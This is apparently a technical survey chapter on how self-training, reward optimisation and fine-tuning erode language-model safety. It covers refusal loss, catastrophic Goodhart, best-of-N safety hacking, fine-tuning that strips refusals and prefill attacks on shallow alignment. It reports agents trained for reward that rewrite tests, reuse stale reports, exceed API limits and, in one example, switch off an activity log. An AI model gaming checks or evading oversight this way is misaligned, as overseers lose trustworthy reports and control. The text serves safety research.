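Jailbreak prompts in the training data mostly strengthened refusals, but ordinary instructions weakened them. When Khattar and colleagues added 50 harmless prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset to the mathematics training data, the harmful-response rate on JailbreakV-28k rose for all five models, by an average of 9 percentage points. Llama-3.2-3B went from 4 to 20 per cent and Llama-3.2-1B from 9 to 22. This is probably because the votes rewarded the models for following instructions, which made them follow harmful ones more often too.

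Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, found larger losses with other forms of self-training. Three small chat models refused 96 to 99 per cent of harmful requests before training and about 70 to 75 per cent after 500 steps, with most of the fall in the first 200. One of the two methods, EVOL-RL, trains models on mathematics, but this result need not contradict the finding that mathematics alone barely matters. EVOL-RL isn't pure sharpening, since *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes it as combining a majority vote with a reward for novelty. The two findings also rest on different measures, because a model that fails to refuse doesn't necessarily give a harmful answer.

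Mixing in other prompts also left the models worse at reasoning than training on mathematics alone. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on the competition problems rose from 24.0 to 37.7 per cent with mathematics alone, but only to between 32.3 and 36.0 per cent with jailbreak prompts added. Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose from 6.5 to 14.0 per cent with mathematics alone, but fell to zero when Llama Artifacts was added. Khattar and colleagues attributed this to a collapse in entropy. The models began to reuse stock phrases whatever the problem, and Llama-3.2-1B often wrote that a problem was a classic whose answer was 0. Similarity had helped refusals win their votes, but now the models were also giving similar responses to questions that needed different answers.

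### Rewarding confidence directly

*Safety Instincts*, whose reversed reward weakened refusals, was mainly an attempt to strengthen them by rewarding confidence. Its measure is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over an answer's $T$ tokens:

$$\bar H = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

For each prompt, the model writes four answers, and GRPO reinforces those with the lowest $\bar H$. The 15,000 training prompts have no labels, and no judge decides which answers are safe. The table shows the average entropies before training and the share of jailbreak attempts that each model resisted, averaged over 20 kinds of attack.

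| Model | Entropy of safe answers | Entropy of harmful answers | Withstood before | Withstood after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 | 84.3% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 | 95.6% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 | 84.7% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 | 82.8% | 99.9% |

DPO on labelled pairs did slightly worse, at 96.0 to 98.2 per cent. Random rewards left Llama-3.1-8B almost unchanged at 85.2 per cent, so the improvement came from rewarding confidence and not from training itself. Scores on mathematics, coding and general reasoning mostly held steady or rose. The gains were less complete against attacks that adapted to the trained model. The Qwen models withstood only 71 to 89 per cent under one such attack, a random search for effective prompts.

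The table shows only averages, but the entropies of safe and harmful answers overlap a good deal. Depending on the model, the averages differ by 0.58 to 1.02 standard deviations. If both sets of entropies followed bell curves of equal width, a random safe answer would have lower entropy than a random harmful one only 66 to 76 per cent of the time. The reward therefore often scores the harmful answer in a pair higher, and the method relies on the reward being right more often than wrong over many prompts.

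Rewarding confidence also relies on a model that already refuses most of the time. If all four answers to a prompt are harmful, the reward still ranks them and reinforces the most confident one. In the training setup that Chen and colleagues criticised, the model learned nothing from a group of equally unsafe answers, whereas a confidence reward would train it to give harmful answers with less hesitation.

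A model can also become too confident in refusing. As training continued, the models sometimes refused harmless questions, and their mathematics scores rose at first and then fell. The reported results come from stopping training after 30 steps. They also depended on the weight of the KL penalty, which limits drift. With a weight of 0.0001, Llama-3.1-8B withstood 99.7 per cent of attacks but lost 5.6 points on a test of general reasoning. With a weight of 0.01, it withstood only 93.6 per cent, because drift was making this model safer and the stronger penalty limited that drift.

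### The price in calibration, variety and stability

A model can keep its refusals and still become less trustworthy about facts. In the five-round experiment by Sumit and colleagues, the model's confidence rose while its accuracy on multiple-choice questions hardly changed, from 57.3 to 56.7 per cent. On the fifth of questions where the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7 to 80.0 per cent. Adjusting the temperature until entropy matched its original level corrected most of the general overconfidence without any labelled answers. However, a single temperature generally can't correct how the model ranks its answers by confidence, so a system that checks only the model's least confident answers would miss more mistakes.

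*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) finds that supervised training keeps confidence calibrated, whereas RL and DPO make models overconfident. The self-training by Sumit and colleagues was also supervised, which suggests that the source of the answers and how many times the model sees them matter too.

The best evidence on variety and stability comes from Mittal and colleagues, who compared sharpening with a task reward for correct solutions. They used the same RL procedure for both and changed only the reward. The table gives the share of problems solved in one attempt and, in brackets, the share solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

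| | Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.2% (76.3%) | 29.5% (45.6%) |
| Sharpening, best point | 40.9% (79.5%) | 35.4% (60.0%) |
| Sharpening, end of training | 1.9% (2.7%) | 12.0% (23.3%) |
| Task reward, end of training | 51.5% (76.9%) | 40.9% (66.7%) |

The sharpening reward rose steadily throughout, so a developer watching only that number would have missed the collapse. Much of the damage came from sharpening's bias towards short answers. But even with a fixed answer length, which removes that bias, Qwen2.5-3B solved 60.0 per cent of problems in one attempt, up from 58.3 before training, and 79.6 per cent within 16 attempts, down from 87.5. The model had become a little more reliable on its most likely solutions and had lost some of the others.

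He et al. found the same rise and fall with five self-generated rewards. Majority voting was among the slowest to degrade, but even its most stable settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Rewards based on average entropy led to repetitive text, because repeating a likely phrase lowers the average entropy. *Safety Instincts* uses a reward of this kind, which is another reason to stop training early. Training on very small sets of problems avoided the collapse.

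### When a model's own answers are a safe guide

Sharpening reinforces safe behaviour on prompts where the safe response already leads, and harmful behaviour where the harmful response leads. This follows the sign rule for the power family, except that each method measures the lead differently. Majority voting counts labels, *Safety Instincts* compares average entropy, and sharpening whole answers compares the probabilities of complete texts. The same prompt can favour refusal by one measure and harm by another, so developers need to check the measure their training uses. An overall refusal rate is a poor substitute because it can hide prompts on which the model nearly always complies. On those prompts, sharpening removes the few refusals that later training could have built on.

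A model can become less safe even when its training starts from requests it handles safely. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) took 20 harmful requests that their models always refused or answered safely. One copy of the model, the teacher, received each request with the word "Excellent" added, and another copy was trained to match the teacher without that word in its prompt. The trained copy then became the next teacher. Compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose from 31 to 97 per cent for Qwen3 14B and from 26 to 94 per cent for Phi-4 14B. The researchers deliberately chose the most harmful point in training for these figures.

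This wasn't pure sharpening, because the added word meant that each round trained the model toward a distribution slightly different from its own. But adding "Excellent" to a request didn't make the untrained models more compliant. The harm appeared only after repeated rounds, so a test of the first teacher would have found nothing wrong.

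## When does training for reward multiply rare harmful behaviour?

Self-training mostly reinforces answers that are already likely, but an external reward can make any answer more likely, including a harmful one that the reference model almost never gave. The earlier calculations assumed that a reward model overrated a single harmful answer by a few multiples of $\beta$. Real reward models make errors of many sizes across a vast number of possible answers, and training favours the most overrated answers.

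### When a few answers are wildly overrated

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the reward into two parts:

$$U = V + X$$

Here $V$ is how good an answer really is and $X$ is the reward model's error. Whether a limit on reverse KL keeps training useful depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The error is heavy-tailed if the probability of a very large one shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve:

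$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{st}\,P(X>t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } s>0$$

With errors like this, a policy can earn unlimited reward while its KL from the reference policy shrinks to zero. Pick a very high reward $t$, and raise the total probability of all answers that score above it to $c/t$. These answers alone now contribute at least $c$ to the expected reward. The cost in KL is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(X>t)}$$

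If the tail were exponential, the logarithm would grow in proportion to $t$ and cancel the $1/t$ in front, so the KL divergence would be about $c$ nats. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly, so the divergence falls towards zero as $t$ rises.

In this invented example, the error exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, and $c = \sqrt{t}$. The last column shows $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, the largest gain possible at the same KL if the error followed a standard normal distribution.

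| Reward threshold | Probability under the reference | Raised to | Reverse KL | Expected reward from these answers | Largest gain with a bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^4$ | $10^{-12}$ | 1% | 0.22 | at least 100 | 0.66 |
| $10^6$ | $10^{-18}$ | 0.1% | 0.034 | at least 1,000 | 0.26 |
| $10^8$ | $10^{-24}$ | 0.01% | 0.0045 | at least 10,000 | 0.09 |

In the bottom row, 9,999 answers in 10,000 are the same as before, so the model is no more useful than it was. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Their theorem rules out an improvement in true quality but not a loss. If the overrated answers are dangerous, training has made them $10^{20}$ times as likely while adding too little KL divergence for any KL monitor to detect.

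A KL penalty is enough when the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit. True quality then rises without limit as the penalty weakens. For example, if quality and error both follow standard normal distributions, a policy 4 nats from the reference gains two standard deviations of each, so half of the extra reward comes from true quality.

Heavy-tailed errors also cause trouble outside KL-based methods. Kwa and colleagues study a system that, like a quantilizer, draws at random from the answers whose reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, heavy-tailed errors again bring average quality back to the reference's level. The quantilizer's cap on harm still holds for any given threshold, but the benefit to weigh against the risk shrinks.

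They then tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat roughly followed a bell curve, as did a smaller reward model's scores for random tokens, but Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A direct search for overrated text found nothing worth exploiting. Giving the best text it found 1 per cent of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from the original model, because the text was so improbable, and would raise the expected reward by only about 0.02. These results are reassuring about two reward models from that period, though a light-tailed reward is only indirect evidence of light-tailed errors.

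The theorem also shows only that bad policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, reward and KL are more likely to grow together, which could let quality rise. They are more worried about a fixed KL limit, because any divergence used to improve ordinary answers could instead be used to make the overrated ones more extreme. A bounded reward, such as a pass-or-fail check, prevents this particular failure.

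### A reward that was right about ordinary behaviour

Most rewards look sensible when somebody chooses them, and *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this. A reward is a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions that a base policy produces. In a traffic simulator, for instance, average speed is a good proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the base policy.

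They prove that the gain in proxy reward, minus a term that grows with chi-squared, guarantees a minimum gain in true reward. To see why, measure both rewards from their averages under the base policy, in units of their standard deviations there. If their correlation is $r$, the proxy equals $r$ times the true reward plus an unrelated remainder with standard deviation $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Drift can raise the average of that remainder by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Hence

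$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With a chi-squared of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.95, the true reward must rise by at least 0.57 if $r$ is 0.9 and at least 0.17 if $r$ is 0.5. If $r$ is 0.5 and the proxy gain is only 0.8, the true reward need not rise at all. A chi-squared limit of 1 would also exclude the policies in the heavy-tail table, whose chi-squared values run from $10^8$ to $10^{16}$, and would let the expected error in that example rise by no more than 0.87.

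The correlation is hard to measure when the harm is rare. Suppose a proxy tracks ordinary quality perfectly but leaves out a disaster that lowers true quality by 1,000 times the standard deviation of ordinary quality and happens once in 10,000 samples. The true correlation is only about 0.1, so the bound is nearly useless. But a developer who drew 1,000 samples would have a 90 per cent chance of seeing no disaster and measuring a perfect correlation.

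The chi-squared in this bound compares the policies' occupancy measures, meaning how often each policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action there. The usual KL penalty compares only the actions chosen within each situation. Consider an agent that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of switching off its activity log at the first of 1,000 steps, and behaves the same afterwards whether the log is on or off. A new policy that always switches the log off, but is otherwise identical, has a KL divergence from the old one of 9.2 nats at the first step and zero afterwards, an average of 0.009 nats per step. Nearly every step now takes place with the log off, compared with about 1 in 10,000 before, so chi-squared over the situations visited is about 10,000. The difference matters most for agents, since the two comparisons are closer for a single written answer, where the text so far includes every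 earlier choice.

Kwa and colleagues note that KL divergence has the same weakness when it compares the situations visited, so the type of divergence matters as well as what it compares.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both changes in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation, RL from human feedback and a small grid world. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising the proxy without a limit broke the correlation and left the true reward below the base policy's. Penalising drift in the situations visited gave a higher true reward than penalising drift in actions in every environment. In some of them, the researchers struggled to find any weight for the action penalty that both prevented hacking and allowed a meaningful improvement. Chi-squared was less sensitive than KL to the choice of weight and often gave a higher true reward.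 The method trains a second network to estimate the divergence, because nobody can directly calculate how often a policy visits each situation.

### Harmful answers that pass a safety filter

Developers can also select for reward without training, and a common precaution is to filter the candidates first. The system draws $N$ answers, discards those that a safety model rejects, and returns the one with the highest score from a reward model. Wachi and colleagues call it safety hacking when the returned answer has passed the filter but is unsafe. They trace it to two causes: contamination, which is the share of accepted answers that are unsafe, and amplification, which is the extent to which selection by reward increases that share.

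Suppose 1 per cent of a model's answers are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than every safe answer. The system then returns an unsafe answer whenever at least one turns up among the $N$ candidates, which has probability

$$1 - 0.99^N$$

This is 10 per cent for 10 candidates, 63 per cent for 100 and 99 per cent for 500. The earlier cap on best-of-N still holds, but at $N = 100$ it allows a hundredfold increase, so it no longer rules anything out.

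Failure depends on whether very high scores are more common among the unsafe answers that pass the filter than among the safe ones, so unsafe answers don't have to beat every safe one. The failure rate tends to 100 per cent if, as $N$ grows, there is always some score that the safe candidates almost never reach and at least one unsafe candidate almost always does. Wachi and colleagues construct cases in which the system fails once $N$ is large enough, even though the average errors of the filter and the reward model are as small as one likes. If one answer in 10,000 is unsafe and top-scoring, about 30,000 candidates give a 95 per cent chance of failure.

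In a simulation, 39 per cent of candidates were safe and accepted, 1 per cent were unsafe and accepted, and the filter rejected the rest. The reward model's errors were five times as large for the unsafe group. The unsafe share of returned answers rose from 2.3 per cent with one candidate to 99.96 per cent with 8,192, by which point the average true reward had dropped from 0.79 to 0.20. Choosing among the accepted answers at random, rather than by the reward model's score, kept the unsafe share near its starting level.

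Their alternative, constrained pessimistic sampling, clips extreme scores, then reweights the accepted answers in the way that is optimal under a chi-squared penalty, rather than always returning the top answer. The chi-squared divergence can't exceed the clipped range of scores divided by $\beta$, however many candidates there are. With a range of $4\beta$ and 1 per cent contamination, the unsafe share therefore stays below 21 per cent for every $N$. This limit is far better than a certain unsafe answer, but it is still about 21 times the contamination rate.

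The effect was much milder in language models. The researchers drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to each of 714 harmful prompts, filtered them with Llama Guard 3, and used another classifier to decide which accepted answers were unsafe. They then ranked the same candidates with two reward models. The last two columns split the failures at 256 candidates by cause.

| Reward model | Unsafe, 1 candidate | Unsafe, 256 candidates | No safe answer available | Unsafe answer outscored a safe one |
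|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The same change in the number of candidates made the system less safe with one reward model and safer with the other. The filter and the candidates were identical, so the difference must come from how each reward model ranked the candidates. With Skywork, pessimistic sampling was less safe than taking the top answer, at 8.7 per cent, because it limited a selection that was improving safety somewhat. Part of the 9.1 per cent may also be disagreement between two imperfect classifiers rather than real harm.

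### Rewards that are accurate but incomplete

A reward can be accurate about everything it measures and still favour harm. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, Shen (2026) built more than 800 tasks in which an agent could do what was asked within the rules stated in its instructions, but could earn more by breaking them. In the API tasks, it had to complete jobs within a limit on calls to an outside service. In the Allocation tasks, it had to divide resources within a budget. In the Validation tasks, it had to repair a piece of work and publish valid test results, but it could change the tests or reuse an old report. A program checked the whole record for violations.

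Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B on such tasks with GRPO, using the task reward alone.

| Tasks | Attempts with a violation, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Validation | 1 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
| Allocation | 24 of 48 | 42 of 48 |
| API, nine cases with no violations before training | 0 of 36 | 32 of 36 |

All the Validation and API violations in the table were profitable, meaning that they earned more than any rule-abiding attempt could have. In Allocation, profitable violations rose from 10 to 20. The agent also became more capable on the API tasks, doing more real work than before when it had permission to make more calls. A developer watching only productivity would have seen this as an improvement. In Validation, the reported score approached its maximum while the amount of real repair fell.

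GRPO can make a rare violation common very quickly because it scales rewards within each group, so the size of the extra reward the violation earned doesn't matter. If one attempt in a group of eight earns slightly more reward than the other seven, which all earn the same, its advantage is about 2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4.

Mixing in ordinary tasks only slowed the rise in violations. With the same amount of training, 19 per cent of API attempts contained profitable violations when a quarter of the tasks rewarded rule-breaking, compared with 81 per cent when all of them did. But after 128 updates, the rate with the quarter mixture had reached 98 per cent.

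Changing the reward was more effective. Shen subtracted 1 from the reward of any attempt with a violation, which makes obeying the rules the best strategy whenever breaking them gains less than 1. When training started from the base model, profitable API violations fell from 12.5 per cent to zero, compared with 70.8 per cent after training on the task reward alone, and real work under full permission still improved. The penalty worked less well on an agent that had already learned to break the rules, whose API attempts with a violation fell only from 44 to 34 of 48.

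### Were the new violations really new?

The 32 violations in the bottom row of the table came from cases where the base model had shown none. Shen calls this emergence, as distinct from amplification. The difference matters for every limit that multiplies a starting rate. If that rate really was zero, a cap on the density ratio should have kept it at zero, and something other than amplification must have produced the violations.

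Four attempts per case are too few to show that the violation rate is zero. A violation with a 20 per cent chance per attempt would be missed in all four attempts 41 per cent of the time. The nine cases were also selected from a set of 12 because they showed no violations. If all 12 had carried the same 7 per cent risk per attempt, about nine would have shown no violations in four attempts by chance alone. In a second API comparison, violations rose from 0 to 21 of 24 attempts across 12 cases where the base model had shown none, but the base model had made only two attempts at each. Most of the apparently new behaviour is therefore probably an amplification of existing behaviour that the first test had too few attempts to detect.

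Still, training can amplify only behaviour that it samples. In the run where a quarter of the tasks were rule-breaking tasks, the model made 2,048 attempts, about 512 of them on those tasks. A violation with a 1 per cent chance per attempt would occur about five times in those 512 attempts, while one with a 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring at all.

But the model doesn't need to have shown the behaviour in a particular case for RL to teach it there. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies how agents decide when to give up on a familiar tool and try another. It finds that RL reinforces a general skill of switching after the familiar tool fails, as long as switching succeeds often enough across all the problems in the run. When successful switches were rare, RL made the agents more attached to the familiar tool. By the same logic,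 a model that is rewarded for exceeding its allowance in a few API cases could learn to do so in cases where it never had.

There is little evidence that training for reward produces a wholly new kind of violation. Shen trained one agent on three types of reporting task and tested it on a fourth, whose rules forbade writing test results by hand. Violations rose from 0 to 2 of 24, which could easily be chance, and neither was profitable.

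### Losing the best answer while the reward rises

RL doesn't reliably amplify the answer with the highest reward, either. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, study how easily a model produces its best answers. They define coverage as

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x)}\right]$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^*_x$ is the set of top-reward answers to prompt $x$. This is the average number of samples needed to see one of them, so a lower number is better.

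They prove that for any small target error $\varepsilon$ there is a problem on which the base model needs at most six samples, but REINFORCE makes the best answer exponentially rare before it recovers. At the worst point, coverage is of the order

$$\mathcal{C}_{\pi_t} = \exp\!\left(\Theta\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}\right)\right)$$

where $\Theta$ hides constant factors. The expected reward rises throughout. Sampling noise can't be the reason, because the proof uses exact gradients and gives each answer its own adjustable score.

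This happens because REINFORCE changes each answer's score in proportion to the answer's probability times its advantage over the average reward. The score of a common, fairly good answer can therefore rise faster than that of a rarer, slightly better one. Suppose the best answer has probability 0.17 and reward 1, a runner-up has probability 0.50 and reward 0.95, and 33 useless answers share the remaining probability. The best answer's score rises by 0.060 per unit of learning rate, while the runner-up's rises by 0.153. After 50 steps at a learning rate of 0.2, the average reward has risen from 0.65 to about 0.82, but the best answer's probability has fallen from 0.17 to about 0.11.

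A KL penalty towards the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. The penalty has to be weak enough to let the policy improve, and a penalty that weak does little to counter the collapse until the best answer has become exponentially rare.

This can help or hurt safety. If the best answer is safe and useful and the runner-up is a common shortcut, training may nearly eliminate the safe answer while every reward curve looks normal. Training may also suppress a rare exploit for a long time when the exploit is the top-scoring answer. The theorem applies to specially built problems, so it doesn't show how often either happens in practice.

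Huang and colleagues propose periodically resetting the KL reference to the latest policy. Each stage can then use a strong penalty, which preserves coverage, and the stages together can still reach the best policy. But after a reset, the penalty no longer measures distance from the model that developers originally tested.

### Which traits spread

The studies so far follow answers or violations that a reward favours directly. A trait can also spread because it happens to accompany rewarded answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to track traits under natural selection. If $w(y)$ is the density ratio between the new policy and the old one, and $z(y)$ measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, then

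$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[z] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[z] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\text{old}}(w, z)$$

This follows because $w$ averages 1 under the old policy. A trait becomes more common exactly when the answers that show it gain more probability than average. If no answer shows the trait, the covariance is zero and the trait can't become more common. In simulations with GRPO, traits spread if they correlated positively with answer quality and declined if they correlated negatively, although the reward didn't depend on them.

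For example, suppose 10 per cent of a model's answers show some trait, and those answers succeed 60 per cent of the time, and the others succeed 50 per cent of the time. If each round of training reweights answers by their success rate, the odds of the trait grow by a factor of 1.2 per round, and after 20 rounds 81 per cent of answers show it. A trait that starts at 1 in 10,000 answers would take about 50 rounds to reach half of them.

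*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) generalises this kind of accounting. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, separates and measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that developers can address the cause of a bad trait. The framework predicts that more varied training, at a fixed amount of compute, favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and produces it.

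The earlier arithmetic shows why variety could matter. If 100 rounds of training are spread evenly over ten environments, a trick that works in only one of them is reinforced for 10 rounds, which multiplies its odds there by about 6. A strategy with the same advantage in every environment is reinforced for all 100 rounds, which multiplies its odds by about 80 million. *Physics of RL*, a forum post with a toy model, similarly finds that enough variety lets reward-seeking take over however unlikely it was at the start.

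The evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of an RL run without safety training, and taught each version that its grader would reward one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions more often did what the grader would reward. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL, and found no such effect.

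## Why does fine-tuning on harmless data weaken refusals?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on ordinary questions and answers can leave a model more willing to answer harmful requests, even though every example is harmless. Training for reward can make a harmful answer more common if the reward favours that answer or something that tends to accompany it, but harmless examples don't favour harmful answers in this way.

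Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on three kinds of data, gave the models 330 harmful instructions, and had GPT-4 score the answers for harmfulness. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten openly harmful examples cost under $0.20 and made it answer nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples with no toxic content, which taught the models to put obedience first, had largely the same effect. Ordinary public instruction sets such as Alpaca and Dolly also weakened safety, though less.

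Qi and colleagues suggested two reasons. The model may forget its safety training while learning something else, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting, or training for helpfulness may conflict with harmlessness. Forgetting should weaken any ability that the new data doesn't exercise, whereas training for helpfulness should weaken refusals in particular.

### Safety in the first few tokens

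*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi et al., 2024) compared pretrained and safety-trained versions of Llama-2 and Gemma, and found that safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of their answers. Once an answer has a compliant opening, the safety-trained model continues it much as the pretrained model would. An attacker who can write the opening words can therefore get past the refusal, and fine-tuning has to change only a few tokens to remove the refusal.

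Suppose a model opens its answer to a harmful request with a refusal 98 per cent of the time and with compliance 2 per cent. If fine-tuning makes the two openings equally likely but doesn't change what follows each one, compliance becomes 25 times as likely. The reverse KL for the whole answer is 1.27 nats, all of it from the opening. Spread over a 500-token answer, that is 0.0025 nats per token, which would hardly show up in a monitor that tracks the average. Ordinary instruction data could easily cause such a shift, because nearly every example answer begins by doing what the user asked.

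Safety training has some effect later in the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Between tokens 20 and 100, ordinary DPO scored 3.3 and a staged training method scored 9.0. The staged method was also more resistant to attacks in which the attacker wrote the start of the answer.

### Why SFT looked like the gentler method

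A shallow safeguard is easy to remove, but that doesn't explain why harmless examples should remove it. The theory of divergences suggests that SFT should preserve old behaviour well, because it minimises the forward KL to its target, which is mass-covering. RL with a KL penalty should be more likely to drop old behaviour, because it minimises the reverse KL to its target, which is mode-seeking.

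In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite. They trained Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following detailed instructions, answering general-knowledge questions, or solving Countdown puzzles, which require combining given numbers to reach a total. For SFT they used correct answers written by a larger Llama model. For RL they used GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then tested each model on the tasks it hadn't trained on, a mathematics test, and two safety tests, WildJailbreak and WildGuardTest. The table gives changes in percentage points for the two larger models, and a negative loss means a slight improvement.

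| Model and training task | SFT: gain on task | SFT: average loss elsewhere | RL: gain on task | RL: average loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
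| Qwen2.5-7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The losses are averages over five tests, only two of which concern safety, so they don't measure how many refusals the models lost. Much of the damage was clearly more general. On AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary chat replies, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against GPT-4 fell from 41.6 per cent to zero after SFT on Countdown, but was 42.0 per cent after RL. A model in that state could fail a refusal test without giving useful help with a crime. These results fit the first explanation, forgetting.

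### One peak or two

To find out why the usual rule failed, Chen and colleagues simulated training with bell curves. The target had an old peak, standing for what the model already knew, with 75 per cent of the probability, and a new peak, standing for the new task, with 25 per cent. They measured how much of the old peak the model still covered:

$$S_{\text{old}} = \frac{1}{0.75}\int \min\{0.75\,p_{\text{old}}(y),\ \pi(y)\}\,dy$$

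This is 1 if the model covers the old peak completely and 0 if it misses it.

In the first simulation, the model was a single bell curve that started on the old peak. By the time its coverage of the new peak had risen by 0.9, it had lost 0.64 of the old peak when trained on the forward KL and 0.70 when trained on the reverse KL. The rule predicts this order and should hold here, because a single bell curve is too rigid to match two peaks.

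In the second simulation, the model had two peaks of its own, one near the old peak and one three units short of the new one. The reverse KL moved the second peak to the new one and barely changed the first. The forward KL stretched the second peak, then drew probability away from the first, with a loss of 0.12. A lower learning rate avoided this loss but kept the model from learning the new peak. Language models can represent many separate behaviours, so the second simulation probably matches them more closely than the first.

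The forward-KL runs drew all their training samples from the new peak, so nothing in the data rewarded the model for keeping the old one. The same is true of SFT in practice, because a mass-covering objective covers only what is in its target, and a set of math solutions contains no harmful requests or refusals.

RL's advantage also had a limit. When the second peak started four to six units from the new one, reverse KL began to lose the old peak too. RL may therefore forget more when a new task is very different from anything the model already does.

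### The model's own answers

GRPO differs from SFT in three ways. It trains on answers the current model has just produced (on-policy data), it usually includes a KL penalty, and it weights each answer by how its reward compares with the others. Chen and colleagues tested the last two separately. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare rewards, learned less than those trained with GRPO but also forgot little, and their largest average loss was 7.7 points. Chen and colleagues therefore credit on-policy data for most of the protection against forgetting, which fits Lambert's observation that on-policy training tends to keep a model near its starting point even without a penalty.

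The answers also have to be recent. SFT on correct answers that the original model had written before training still caused severe forgetting. When the researchers collected fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT reached the same accuracy as training on the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. SFT on answers saved from an RL run caused only slightly more forgetting than RL.

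### Does distance from the base predict forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, also found that RL forgets less, and explained it by distance. Many different policies can solve a new task, and RL tends to find one close to where it started. Let $S$ be the set of correct answers and $\pi_0$ the original model. Of all the policies that are always correct, the one with the lowest reverse KL keeps the model's own correct answers in their original proportions:

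$$q(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)}{\pi_0(S)} \ \text{ for } y \in S, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q\,\Vert\,\pi_0) = -\log \pi_0(S)$$

If the base model already solves a problem a quarter of the time, the closest policy that always solves it is only 1.39 nats away. If SFT instead teaches the model to reproduce one expert solution that it would have written once in a million attempts, the new policy is just as correct but 13.8 nats away. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that RL with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the closest correct policy that the model can represent, though neural networks don't generally satisfy the conditions of the proof.

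They then looked for a measure that predicts forgetting regardless of the training method. Hundreds of full training runs on a language model would have taken too much compute, so they used a small image network. They first trained it to classify pictures of digits and clothes, then trained it further on digits alone, counting any even digit as a correct label for an even number. The table shows how well each measure of change predicted the loss on clothes, given as the share of variance that a quadratic fit explains ($R^2$).

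| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Size of the change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Size of the change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

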